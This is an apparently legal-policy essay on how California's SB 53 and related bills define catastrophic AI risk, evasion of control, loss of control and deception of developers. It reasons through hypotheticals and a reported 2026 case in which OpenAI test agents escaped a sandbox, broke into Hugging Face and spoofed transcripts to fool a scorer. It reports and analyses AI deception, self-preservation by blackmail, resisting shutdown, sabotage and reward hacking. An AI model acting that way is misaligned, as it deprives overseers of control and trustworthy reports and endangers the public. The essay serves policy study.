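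The same test gives an awkward result when good oversight fails. Suppose the technician can see every command, understands what is happening and has a stop button, but freezes for ninety seconds. The agent has done the same thing it did when nobody was watching, yet SB 53's clause probably does not apply, because a human was overseeing the conduct. The first version of RAISE would still have covered it, since he did not intervene. It is less clear whether SB 1047's word "limited" would have covered this case, but it would have covered the one in which the technician saw only the number of tests.

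Deception raises a different problem. If the technician asks why so many relays are in test mode, the agent might falsely answer that they are spares in a warehouse, and he might then let it continue. A human would have formally reviewed and approved the conduct, but his approval would not have restrained the agent, because the agent controlled what he knew.

SB 53's wording is a reason to disregard an approval obtained by deception. The clause includes "theft by false pretense", in which the victim hands over property because the thief has deceived him. If a deceived person's approval counted as meaningful oversight, the clause would not cover an agent that tricked its own user into authorizing a payment, although this is a typical theft by false pretense. SB 53 also addresses deception in its list of critical safety incidents, which a developer could cite as a reason to leave deception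 out of this clause. That provision covers only deception of the developer, however, and the technician works for a customer.

These disputes matter more after an incident than before one, because the definition concerns a risk and a developer cannot know how closely each customer will supervise an agent. If the developer can foresee that some customers will leave the agent running overnight, its framework must cover the risk, even if other customers will supervise more closely.

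### Murder and the missing state of mind

Murder and theft both depend on the person's state of mind. In California, murder requires malice, which means either an intention to kill or a conscious disregard for human life. Theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property. SB 53 requires a court to imagine a human doing what the model did, but it does not specify that human's state of mind.

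The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" has two plausible readings. Under one, only the act matters. Under the other, the law imputes intent to the model. A third reading, that nothing a model does could be murder because it has no state of mind, is less plausible. It would leave the list of crimes with no effect, which the phrase seems meant to prevent.

On the act-only reading, a court would assume the state of mind that the crime requires and ask whether someone who did the same thing with that state of mind would have committed the crime. SB 1047 came close to requiring this in June 2024, when it referred to "a human with the requisite mental state". This test is easy to apply but covers far too much. Suppose a model miscalculates a drug dose and 60 patients die. A human who prescribed the same dose in order to kill them would be a murderer, so the model's mistake would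 count as murder. Almost any other death that an unsupervised model caused would count too, so the list of crimes would exclude very little.

The alternative is to infer a state of mind from what the AI knew and did, as juries do with human defendants because they cannot observe intentions directly. The relay agent was instructed not to touch live lines. It used someone else's password and, in one version, gave a false explanation when the technician asked. A person who behaved like this would struggle to persuade a jury that he had made an innocent mistake. By contrast, the model that got the dose wrong did nothing to suggest an intention to kill.

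Scholars disagree about whether a machine can have intentions. Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that an AI system could itself satisfy the mental requirements of a crime. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin deny in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that present AI agents have intentions as humans do. They favour objective standards, which can include presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. A court could impute intent on either view, because it would infer the intent from the model's conduct and would not need to establish what happens inside the model. The stakes are also lower than in the debate about criminal liability, because SB 53 uses the names of crimes to classify a risk and does not make the model or the developer guilty of murder.

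Imputing intent to a model is also difficult. Suppose the relay agent had opened a file stating that three hospitals depended on the line. A person who had just read the file could hardly claim not to know about the hospitals, but with a model it may be unclear whether the file influenced what it did next. A plan in the agent's log that mentioned the hospitals would be better evidence, although it may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

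The drafting history does not settle which of the two readings is right. SB 1047's drafters may have deleted "requisite mental state" because they thought nobody should simply assume such a state, or because they thought the phrase redundant. The California Legislature's text of the enrolled bill refers to a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This phrase describes the crime, not the model, and mainly excludes offences that a person can commit without serious fault, such as breaking a technical rule by accident.

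The Assembly committee described a model's conduct in terms of its purpose. Its SB 53 analyses cite a test in which researchers told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In July the committee wrote that the model had "blackmailed the engineer as a means of self-preservation", and in September, more cautiously, that it had "indicated an intent to blackmail" him. Extortion is one of the crimes on SB 53's list, and the committee's description is close to what a court would conclude if it imputed intent. Under the act-only reading, the committee would not have needed to mention self-preservation.

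Imputing intent is the better reading because it gives the list of crimes some effect and separates misalignment from plain malfunction in roughly the right place. But the text does not require it, and a regulator seeking the widest coverage could reasonably argue for the act-only reading.

### Cyberattacks with and without a supervisor

The problem of mental states mostly doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because SB 53 covers conduct that "is" a cyberattack, without comparing it to a human's conduct. Nobody has to decide what an imaginary person was thinking. It is still unclear whether the word "attack" implies hostility, since neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 defines "cyberattack". The technical sense covers breaking into a computer system or disrupting it without permission, while a narrower sense also requires that the attacker be trying to do harm.

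The relay agent carried out a cyberattack in the technical sense, but not in the narrower one, because it aimed only to finish the tests. The technical sense seems preferable because a company that finds an intruder in its network will call it an attack before it knows what the intruder wants. A developer would still have a serious argument that an agent taking a shortcut is not an attacker.

The oversight condition causes more trouble because it probably excludes an attacker who supervises the model closely, like the extortionist at the water utility. Suppose a former grid company employee wants to cause a blackout. He has a model look for a way into the relay system and approves each command before the model runs it. On the natural reading, the clause does not cover this attack either. It probably would if he had given the model a single instruction and left it to work unsupervised. SB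 53's wording on cyber harm therefore fits misalignment better than misuse.

A narrower reading of "oversight" and "supervision" would avoid this result. The words might refer only to checks by someone who would stop the model from doing harm, such as an honest user or the developer. The saboteur wants the blackout, so he would not count. The attack would then have no meaningful human oversight however closely he follows it, and the clause would mainly leave out authorized work, such as a security test that a company orders on its own network.

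The committee's September analysis gives the rival reading some support. It warned that malicious entities, including state-sponsored ones, could use models to attack power grids. It also justified the list of dangerous conduct by pointing out that a large cyberattack once required a skilled computer scientist. Both concerns are about human attackers, and a clause that leaves out the attackers who work most closely with a model would be an odd way to address them.

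But both passages also appear, nearly word for word, in the July analysis, when the draft still covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" under any degree of supervision. The committee may have kept its old explanation after the clause changed. The enacted text refers to "human" oversight, not to lawful or responsible oversight, and in ordinary English a person can oversee a crime. A court would also tend to treat the deletion of "assist" as deliberate. The natural reading is therefore more likely to prevail, even though it makes the law stranger.

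The gap may matter less in practice. Agents are useful to attackers partly because they work without supervision, so few attackers will approve every command. If a person names a target and the model then tries thousands of ways in, the state could argue that the individual steps had no meaningful oversight. But that argument could also apply to a careful engineer, who does not approve each of an agent's thousands of steps either, and the developer could not then rely on the engineer's supervision.

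### What the shorter list of crimes leaves out

SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE covered any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was narrower, but it covered every "serious or violent felony", which in California includes arson. As enacted, SB 53 lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft.

The most important omission is the destruction of property by means other than a cyberattack. Suppose an agent is fully authorized to run the pumps and valves of an oil terminal. To prevent an upcoming inspection that would take it out of service, the agent overfills the storage tanks until they catch fire. The staff escape unhurt, but the fire destroys $2 billion of property. If a court imputes intent, a human who did this would be guilty of arson, so SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE cover the case. The autonomous-conduct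 clause in SB 53 probably does not, because the agent stole nothing, injured nobody, and had permission to operate the valves, which makes it hard to call the fire a cyberattack. The state would have to rely on the evading-control clause.

SB 53's clause also omits manslaughter. If an agent in charge of a railway's signals ignores clear warnings and 120 passengers die, a court might find a conscious disregard for life, which is enough for murder in California. If the evidence shows only gross carelessness, a human would be guilty of manslaughter at most, so the clause does not apply. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE expressly mentioned gross negligence and would probably have covered this case, since 120 deaths also exceed RAISE's original threshold.

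Both earlier texts also counted soliciting a crime or aiding and abetting it, so the clause covered a model that helped a human criminal, as long as nobody was paying much attention to what the model did. SB 53 mentions neither, but this changes less than it seems to, because California law treats a person who aids a murder as guilty of the murder itself. An unsupervised model that knowingly helped a murderer might therefore still fall under the clause.

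An AI system can cause a disaster without doing anything criminal. Suppose a hospital tells its AI purchasing agent never to run out of a certain heart drug. The agent signs lawful contracts for nearly all of the region's supply, and 80 patients at other hospitals die because they can't get the drug. A human buyer who did the same would probably not have committed a crime. None of the three versions of the autonomous-conduct clause applies to this case. Only SB 1047's catch-all might have covered the deaths.

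A short list is defensible because a developer can assess its model for cyberattacks and four familiar crimes much more easily than for every offence in the Penal Code that requires some degree of fault. The committee presented the September amendments as a response to opponents' concerns, which presumably included the difficulty of assessing models for so many offences. But adding arson and sabotage would have left developers with nearly as much certainty, and an agent with control of industrial equipment is more likely to destroy property than to steal it.

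### One power outage under three laws

The differences are easiest to see when the outcome stays the same. Suppose a power outage ruins transformers, frozen food and half-finished microchips worth $1.5 billion but hurts nobody. The outage is a single incident, and the damage exceeds the severity threshold in SB 1047, the first version of RAISE and SB 53. It could happen in three ways: the saboteur directs a model and approves every command, the relay agent breaks in to finish its tests, or an agent with permission to adjust the relays misplaces a decimal point, so they do not respond to a dangerous current.

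| Text | Saboteur directs a model | Agent breaks in to finish its task | Agent misplaces a decimal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, enrolled | covered, as a cyberattack | covered, as a cyberattack or a crime | perhaps, under the catch-all |
| RAISE, first version | not covered | covered, as a crime | not covered, unless a human would have been reckless |
| SB 53, enacted | probably not covered | covered, if breaking in is a "cyberattack" | not covered |

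SB 1047 covers the saboteur because its separate clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure has no condition about oversight. The developer's main defence would be that its model made no real difference. According to Calvin, the August amendments made a developer responsible for a malicious actor's harm only if its model "materially enabled" that actor, and a former employee who still had every password might not have needed help. But the bill also covers harm that a model caused, and in this case the model itself ran the commands.

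The version of RAISE in AGORA's text, which the legislature passed first, has no clause for cyberattacks, and its autonomous-conduct clause requires that there be no meaningful human intervention. That clause would have covered the blackout that the relay agent caused, though no one wanted it, because a human who did the same would have damaged property at least recklessly, which is a crime in New York. The saboteur planned his blackout and intervened at every step, so the act would not have covered it. If he had given a single order and left, RAISE might have covered that too, subject to its extra conditions for harm by an intervening human actor.

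Whether SB 53's clause covers the outage caused by the relay agent depends on the meaning of "cyberattack", which the act does not define. The clause covers the outage if using another employee's password to disable the relays is a cyberattack, but not if a cyberattack requires a hostile aim, because damaging transformers is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The amended New York act and the Illinois act borrow the definition that contains this clause, so the same question will arise under them.

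The misplaced decimal point is a plain malfunction, and the drafters may have intended to exclude it. SB 1047's catch-all might still have covered it, since an outage on this scale is arguably a grave harm to public safety. Even then, the developer would have breached its duty only if the risk had been unreasonable.

The result under SB 53 could change if the outage also killed 60 people who depend on ventilators at home. A court that looked only at the act would have to treat the misplaced decimal point as murder, because a human who set the relays wrongly in order to kill those people would be a murderer. A court that imputed intent would not have to do so, but it might still find that the relay agent's conduct would be murder, provided the agent had information about the danger to life and went ahead anyway. It could find this even if breaking in were not a cyberattack.

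## Clauses on evading control, loss of control and deception

The agent that set fire to the oil terminal to avoid an inspection committed none of the crimes on SB 53's list. The law may still cover the fire, because under SB 53 a model that evades human control can pose a catastrophic risk without committing any crime. SB 53 also requires developers to report some losses of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. These provisions describe what a misaligned system does, so a court doesn't have to ask whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it.

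### Evading control

In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, the evading-control clause reads in full "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user," with no condition about human oversight. The rest of the definition of catastrophic risk still applies, including the severity threshold and the single-incident condition. A model that copies itself to a rented server and then does nothing has evaded control, but it poses a catastrophic risk only if mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage could foreseeably follow.

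The oil terminal agent fits the clause well, because it started the fire to stop its operators from taking it out of service. If it had caused the same damage by overfilling the tanks only to increase throughput, and would have stopped when told to, the clause would not cover it, because it would not have evaded anyone. The clause also does not cover the hospital purchasing agent that bought up a region's supply of a heart drug, because that agent did what the hospital had asked.

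SB 53 defines neither "evading" nor "control". Elsewhere in the definitions, "control" describes one company's power over another, which doesn't help interpret the clause on evading control. The provision on deception refers to a developer's "controls" in the plural, which seems to mean particular safeguards. The singular presumably means the more general power to direct the model.

"Evading" describes something the model does. If a network fault prevents a shutdown command from reaching a model that flies delivery drones, the company has lost control of the model, but the model has not evaded anything. Some summaries don't make this distinction. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, for example, gives "loss of control" as the third route to a catastrophic risk, which makes the clause sound broader than it is.

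The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the idea of evasion loosely. Its September 2025 analysis lists tests in which AI models showed "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". In one, a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor, which is clearly evasion. In another, models that were losing at chess hacked the opposing program to make it forfeit. The committee also mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and claimed to have impaired vision. Neither the chess-playing models nor GPT-4 stopped anyone from switching them off. If their conduct counts as evasion, the clause covers a model that gets around a restriction as well as one that escapes control. But the examples are weak evidence of what the clause means, because the committee wrote of evading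 "oversight" and the statute refers to "control".

### What counts as losing control

SB 53 separately requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", even if only one person is injured. The provision does not specify who must lose control or how, so the network fault would count if a drone then hit and injured someone. This makes it broader than the evading-control clause, except that it applies only after the harm has happened.

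Researchers disagree about what "loss of control" means. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper adds that a chatbot has technically caused a loss of control if it gets around a guardrail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the main definitions and finds that they differ on whether people must be unable to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases where systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The European code of practice refers only to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that the European wording arguably covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. The safety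 report's wording does not, because the user easily regained control.

The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as requiring that there be no clear path to regaining it. This definition would make a poor trigger for a reporting duty, because developers would have to tell the state only about events that nobody had a clear way to stop. Suppose a model takes over a hospital's ventilators and two patients die before engineers disconnect it an hour later. The developer would not have to report this, because there was a clear path to regaining control.

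Definitions that include a level of severity also fit SB 53 badly, because the statute sets its own level. The research organization RAND refers to "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", but SB 53 requires a report after a single injury. Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and falls below about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is worse but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Most events that developers would have to report under SB 53 would count only as deviations on this scale.

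Other definitions are too broad. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), control is lost when developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behavior. But nobody can predict everything a model will do, and a model that surprises its developer may still obey every command. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from safety engineering, where a loss of control means that a system operates outside the limits its controls are supposed to enforce. A court could then ask clear questions about who was supposed to enforce the limit and why they failed. Taken literally, though, this definition would turn most malfunctions into losses of control, including the case at the water utility, where a model misread a unit and took the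 disinfectant outside its safe range.

The European definition fits SB 53 best, as long as a single mistake is not enough to show that people have lost the ability to "reliably direct" a model. A reasonable test is whether a correction would have worked. The model that misread the unit would have used the right one after being corrected, whereas the agent that locked the operators out of the plant had already overridden their corrections.

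A regulator who wanted more reports could rely on the committee's description of loss of control, in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". This description would cover an unsupervised model that injured someone through a simple error. It would also barely distinguish losing control of a model from choosing not to supervise it.

Researchers often distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it. A provision on "loss of control" can cover both, while one on "evading" control covers only the active kind. Courts generally assume that a legislature means different things by different words, which supports this reading.

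### Deceiving the developer

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the one concerning deception can occur before anyone has been harmed. A developer therefore has to report a warning sign only if it falls into that category, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The category is easy to overlook. For example, the California Assembly's background paper for an August 2026 hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

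A developer must report an incident of this kind only if all of the following are true:

- The model used "deceptive techniques".
- It used them against its developer.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.
- The manner in which it happened "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Forging a log is plainly deceptive, but switching it off is less clearly so, particularly if the model records having done it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A model may be using every available means to finish its task without trying to hide anything.

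The statute covers deception even if it fails, because "to subvert" controls describes the aim of a technique, not its result. A forged log therefore counts even if an engineer spots it immediately. This matters because a developer is more likely to discover failed attempts than successful ones.

The exception for evaluations in California's AI law covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* (July 2026) reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models broke out, but that evaluation measured hacking ability. Nor does the exception apply if a model forges its developer's security logs during a chemistry test. The case is harder when a test is meant to provoke one deception and the model also commits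 another. Suppose researchers plant a fake password to see whether a model will lie about using it, and the model lies but also alters the records of the company's real network. The lie falls within the exception, but the altered records probably do not, because nobody designed the test to produce them.

The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest to meet because it includes the whole definition of catastrophic risk, with its severity threshold. A model that falsely claims to have checked its code has deceived its developer, but this is unlikely to materially increase the risk of 51 deaths. A model that hides its access to the controls of a power grid is much more likely to meet the requirement.

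It is also unclear what the increase is measured against. If it is measured against what the developer already believed, a model known to deceive might never trigger a report, because each new lie would only confirm that belief. It makes more sense to compare the model with one that had not deceived anyone. Even then, the developer makes the first judgment and holds most of the evidence. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI agents that broke their operators' rules, notes that the organization running an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing of disclosure. It finds that nearly every incident it examined appears to fall outside this provision, though it leaves the legal question to a separate analysis.

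### Four hard cases

An engineer at a gas company wants to destroy a pipeline. The model he uses refuses to raise the pressure above a safe limit because its developer trained it to refuse. He persuades the model that it is running a simulation, then has it raise the pressure while he watches each step. The pipeline explodes and kills 60 people.

The evading-control clause probably does not apply, because the engineer defeated the restriction and the model followed his instructions throughout, though the state could argue that the model evaded its developer's control by abandoning the restriction. There was probably no loss of control either, because the engineer could have stopped the model at any moment. It is also doubtful that the autonomous-conduct clause applies, as it was for the saboteur who approved every command. A deliberate mass killing might therefore fall outside the definition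 of catastrophic risk. If the engineer had instead altered the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, the developer would have to report the deaths under a separate provision on unauthorized access to weights.

**A model that obeys its user against its developer.** A developer discovers a fault in its model and sends every copy a command to stop. A mining company has told its copy to run the ventilation fans without interruption, so that copy blocks the command and falsely confirms that it has stopped. A week later, the fault cuts off the air to an occupied tunnel and 55 miners die.

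The evading-control clause covers this case even though the mining company was satisfied with the model, because the clause refers to the developer "or" the user, and evading either one is enough. It is less clear that anyone lost control in the reporting provision's sense, because the company could still have switched the model off. But the model deceived the developer with the false confirmation in order to defeat the developer's controls. If this deception also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, even if no miners had died.

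The word "or" could also lead to the absurd result that a model evades control when it refuses a user's request because its developer forbids such requests. A court could avoid this by treating the user's control as limited from the start by the developer's rules. An open refusal also leaves the user free to switch the model off.

**A trusted model that sabotages its work.** A manufacturer uses a model to write software for insulin pumps. Without being told to, the model adds a flaw that will make the pumps deliver an overdose on a certain date, and disguises it so that reviewers will approve the code. On that date, 90 patients die. The model never left the manufacturer's computers or exceeded its permissions, and anyone could have shut it down.

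The evading-control clause is better read as covering the sabotage. The clause would not apply if control meant only the ability to shut a model down, but the manufacturer controlled the software by reviewing it, and the model got the flaw past that review. Correction would also have failed if the model, when told to remove the flaw, would have hidden it somewhere else. A developer could object that any bad code would then count as evasion, but an ordinary bug is not disguised. On the same reasoning, the deaths are reportable as a loss of control. The deception provision does not apply, because the model deceived the manufacturer, not its own developer. It could apply if the model had hidden a flaw in its developer's monitoring software.

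**A system that people gradually stop supervising.** A regional authority uses a model to decide when to release water from a dam. At first, engineers check every decision. After two years without incident, they approve the decisions without reading them, and after five years, the authority no longer employs anyone who could make them. The model keeps the reservoir high to generate more electricity, as its instructions require. A storm arrives, the dam overflows, and 70 people drown.

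The model did not evade anyone in this case, and research on loss of control often treats such cases separately. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as different risks, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies overdependence as accidental rather than adversarial. Whether the authority lost control in SB 53's sense depends on whether any employee could still have opened the gates by hand. If so, the authority had only neglected its control. If nobody knew how, the authority had lost control, and the developer would have to report the deaths once it learned of them.

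However, the developer might not have had to assess this risk beforehand. The evading-control clause does not apply, and the model's conduct probably would not be murder if a human had done it, unless the model had disregarded a clear warning about the storm. In this case, the reporting duty is broader than the duty to assess.

### Assessing a risk and reporting an event

For misaligned models, the difference is usually reversed. The evading-control clause is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so it affects the framework duty, which applies before any incident. The committee expected a framework to explain whether catastrophic risks "arise from misuse or model evasion". The enacted list of framework contents does not use those words, and the closest item is the one on internal use.

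Suppose a developer lets a model run training experiments overnight. One night the model gives itself administrator rights and takes over machines reserved for another team, openly recording both steps in its log. Engineers revoke the rights in the morning. This is evidence that the model might evade control when more is at stake, and if the resulting risk is foreseeable and material, a large developer must address it under its framework. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. But because nobody was hurt or deceived, this is not a critical safety incident, and the developer would not have to file an incident report even if the same thing happened every week.

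The result is similar for a model that lies to its developer only in tests designed to make it lie. The test results belong in the developer's assessment of the model, but the exception for evaluations exempts them from incident reporting. A frontier developer too small for the framework and assessment duties to apply would not have to disclose either example.

Assessment is also a weaker source of information for the state. The developer writes the summaries, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check its account. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company has a reason to assess less. SB 53's duty to summarize "any assessment" of internal use has this weakness. The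 developer's own framework may promise more, but only if the developer chooses to.

### How narrow a reporting duty should be

The legislature narrowed the reporting duty on purpose. The July 2025 draft would have covered more events, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Incident | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or alteration or removal of, model weights | always | only if it results in death or bodily injury |
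| Loss of control | if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | the same, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Both versions included the fourth kind, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The change to the first row matters for misalignment because the provision does not specify who removes the weights. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server without permission would have triggered a report under the draft, but under the enacted law it would trigger one only if someone were hurt as a result. Property damage also matters less than it did. If an agent resists shutdown and destroys $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone, the damage is too small to be a catastrophic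 risk that has materialized, and the loss of control is not reportable on its own.

These cuts were among the September 2025 concessions to the bill's opponents. Senator Wiener has defended the result as a workable compromise, telling KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that would be meaningful and that the governor would sign. He added that he did not consider the work finished.

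There are also practical arguments for a narrow duty. An injury is easier to identify than a loss of control, so a developer knows more clearly when it must report. A state office that received every suspicious log entry might miss the important ones. Developers' own staff already have to sort through large numbers of automated alerts, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The exception for evaluations also protects useful research, because a company that had to report every lie its tests provoked might run fewer tests.

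Critics reply that a narrow reporting duty defeats its purpose. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reports are meant to produce information, but the provision on deception requires the developer to have much of that information before it reports anything. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, as well as events that are unexpected or reveal a security failure. Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The gap extends beyond the United States. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

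The critics have the stronger argument on loss of control. A report under SB 53 needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so filing one does not in itself expose a company to bad publicity. A duty this light can reasonably cover more events than a duty to hand over logs or submit to an investigation. The worry about too many reports is more persuasive for deception, because models may mislead their developers in many trivial ways, so some test of seriousness is needed.

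According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for SB 53 to be strengthened since the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Restoring SB 53's July 2025 wording would not be enough. The model that gave itself administrator rights overnight took no weights, damaged no property and deceived nobody, so its developer would have had nothing to report under that draft either.

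## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the definitions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. SB 53 had been in force for six months. The intrusion tests whether SB 53's definitions cover a misaligned system, because there was no human attacker.

### From a hacking test to a real intrusion

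The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work because it wanted to measure its models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and OpenAI gave them access to the agents' transcripts.

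About 30 to 40 percent of the target programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July they left one another messages on an internal OpenAI server meant only for supplying software packages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, then entered Hugging Face's systems using exposed login credentials and further flaws they found there. About 700 agents took part.

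According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had described the aim as stealing the answers to the test. The agents had already worked out how to generate the codes that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

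Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the breach the next day and announced this publicly on 21 July. It had received earlier warnings. Agents had built a similar message board in May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call team said there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity crashed the package server, and OpenAI discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights over it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It now accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

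The impossible tasks, the missing filters and the shared server were certainly causes of the intrusion. But the instructions told each agent to use one specified flaw in one assigned program, and warned that other approaches would fail. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it because they thought it would help the group. Nobody at OpenAI intended them to join it, so the intrusion counts as misalignment even if better engineering would have prevented it.

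### How closely the intrusion matches "catastrophic risk"

The agents' conduct fits SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk well. They evaded their developer's control by getting around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, and they carried out what nearly everyone, including Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), has called a cyberattack. This usage suggests that a "cyberattack" does not require a hostile aim, since the agents were pursuing a passing score and had no evident intent to harm Hugging Face. News reports from 2026 cannot prove what legislators meant in 2025, but they are some evidence of the word's ordinary meaning.

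The autonomous-conduct clause also requires that there be no meaningful human oversight. Nobody at OpenAI was following the agents when they entered Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company noticed only six days after the attack ended, so nobody there could have overseen it. OpenAI could point out that its staff had looked into the agents' behavior in late June and decided to let the evaluation continue, but that decision was about an earlier run, and the people who made it did not understand what the message board was for.

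Even the single-incident condition is fairly easy to meet. Seven hundred agents took thousands of separate actions, but they shared credentials, divided up the work and followed assignments from a few coordinators, so a developer would struggle to describe their actions as unrelated events.

Under SB 53, the intrusion doesn't count as a catastrophic risk that materialized, because the harm fell below the law's severity threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and no public estimate of the damage comes close to $1 billion. The law accurately describes this kind of conduct, but treats it as a catastrophe only if the harm reaches that threshold.

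The match still matters for the framework duty, because after July 2026 no large developer can plausibly claim that an attack by its own agents during testing is unforeseeable. The risk of an attack causing a billion dollars in damage may or may not be "material", depending on the model, but a developer would find it hard to defend a framework that left out the possibility.

### The incidents that require harm

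In July, Arnold and Llerena examined the four categories of critical safety incident and found that three do not apply to the intrusion, because each requires actual harm. No one was hurt through unauthorized access to model weights or a loss of control, and no catastrophic risk materialized. They also considered the laws of New York and Illinois, which use the same four categories but were not yet in force.

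Because nobody was injured, no one has to decide whether OpenAI "lost control" in the legal sense. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI took the agents' first message board offline and closed the route they had used to gain administrator rights, but within days other agents had built a new board and found another way out. That suggests OpenAI's corrections did not work. However, it could have shut down every agent at any time if it had known it needed to.

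John Lindsay, OpenAI's representative at a California hearing on 10 August, would not classify the event. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records him saying that loss of control depends on several factors, such as whether humans could contain the model and whether it was "directed towards the objective it was given". The factor about objectives would be a poor legal test, because a misaligned system may pursue its assigned objective by means that no one would have permitted. The agents pursued a passing score throughout, so by that test they were under control while they broke into another company.

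### What the falsified logs change

The remaining category, deception of the developer, has several conditions. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might meet some of them but doubted that it met them all. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had just used every available means to finish their tasks.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, published on 26 August, largely removes that doubt. Some agents built a tool that let a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and they shared it on the message board. The investigators found clear signs of its use in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they examined. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts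 in some way.

Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique under any ordinary meaning of the words. It is less clear that the agents used it "against the frontier developer". In every case the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a model that cheats on a test is deceiving the scorer rather than the company.

That argument is weak, because developers use scorers to find out what their models did. Similarly, a carmaker that rigs an emissions test deceives the regulator, even if only a machine takes the reading. The scorer that the agents expected did not exist, but that does not help OpenAI. The provision covers failed attempts, and agents can attempt to defeat a check that they wrongly believe exists.

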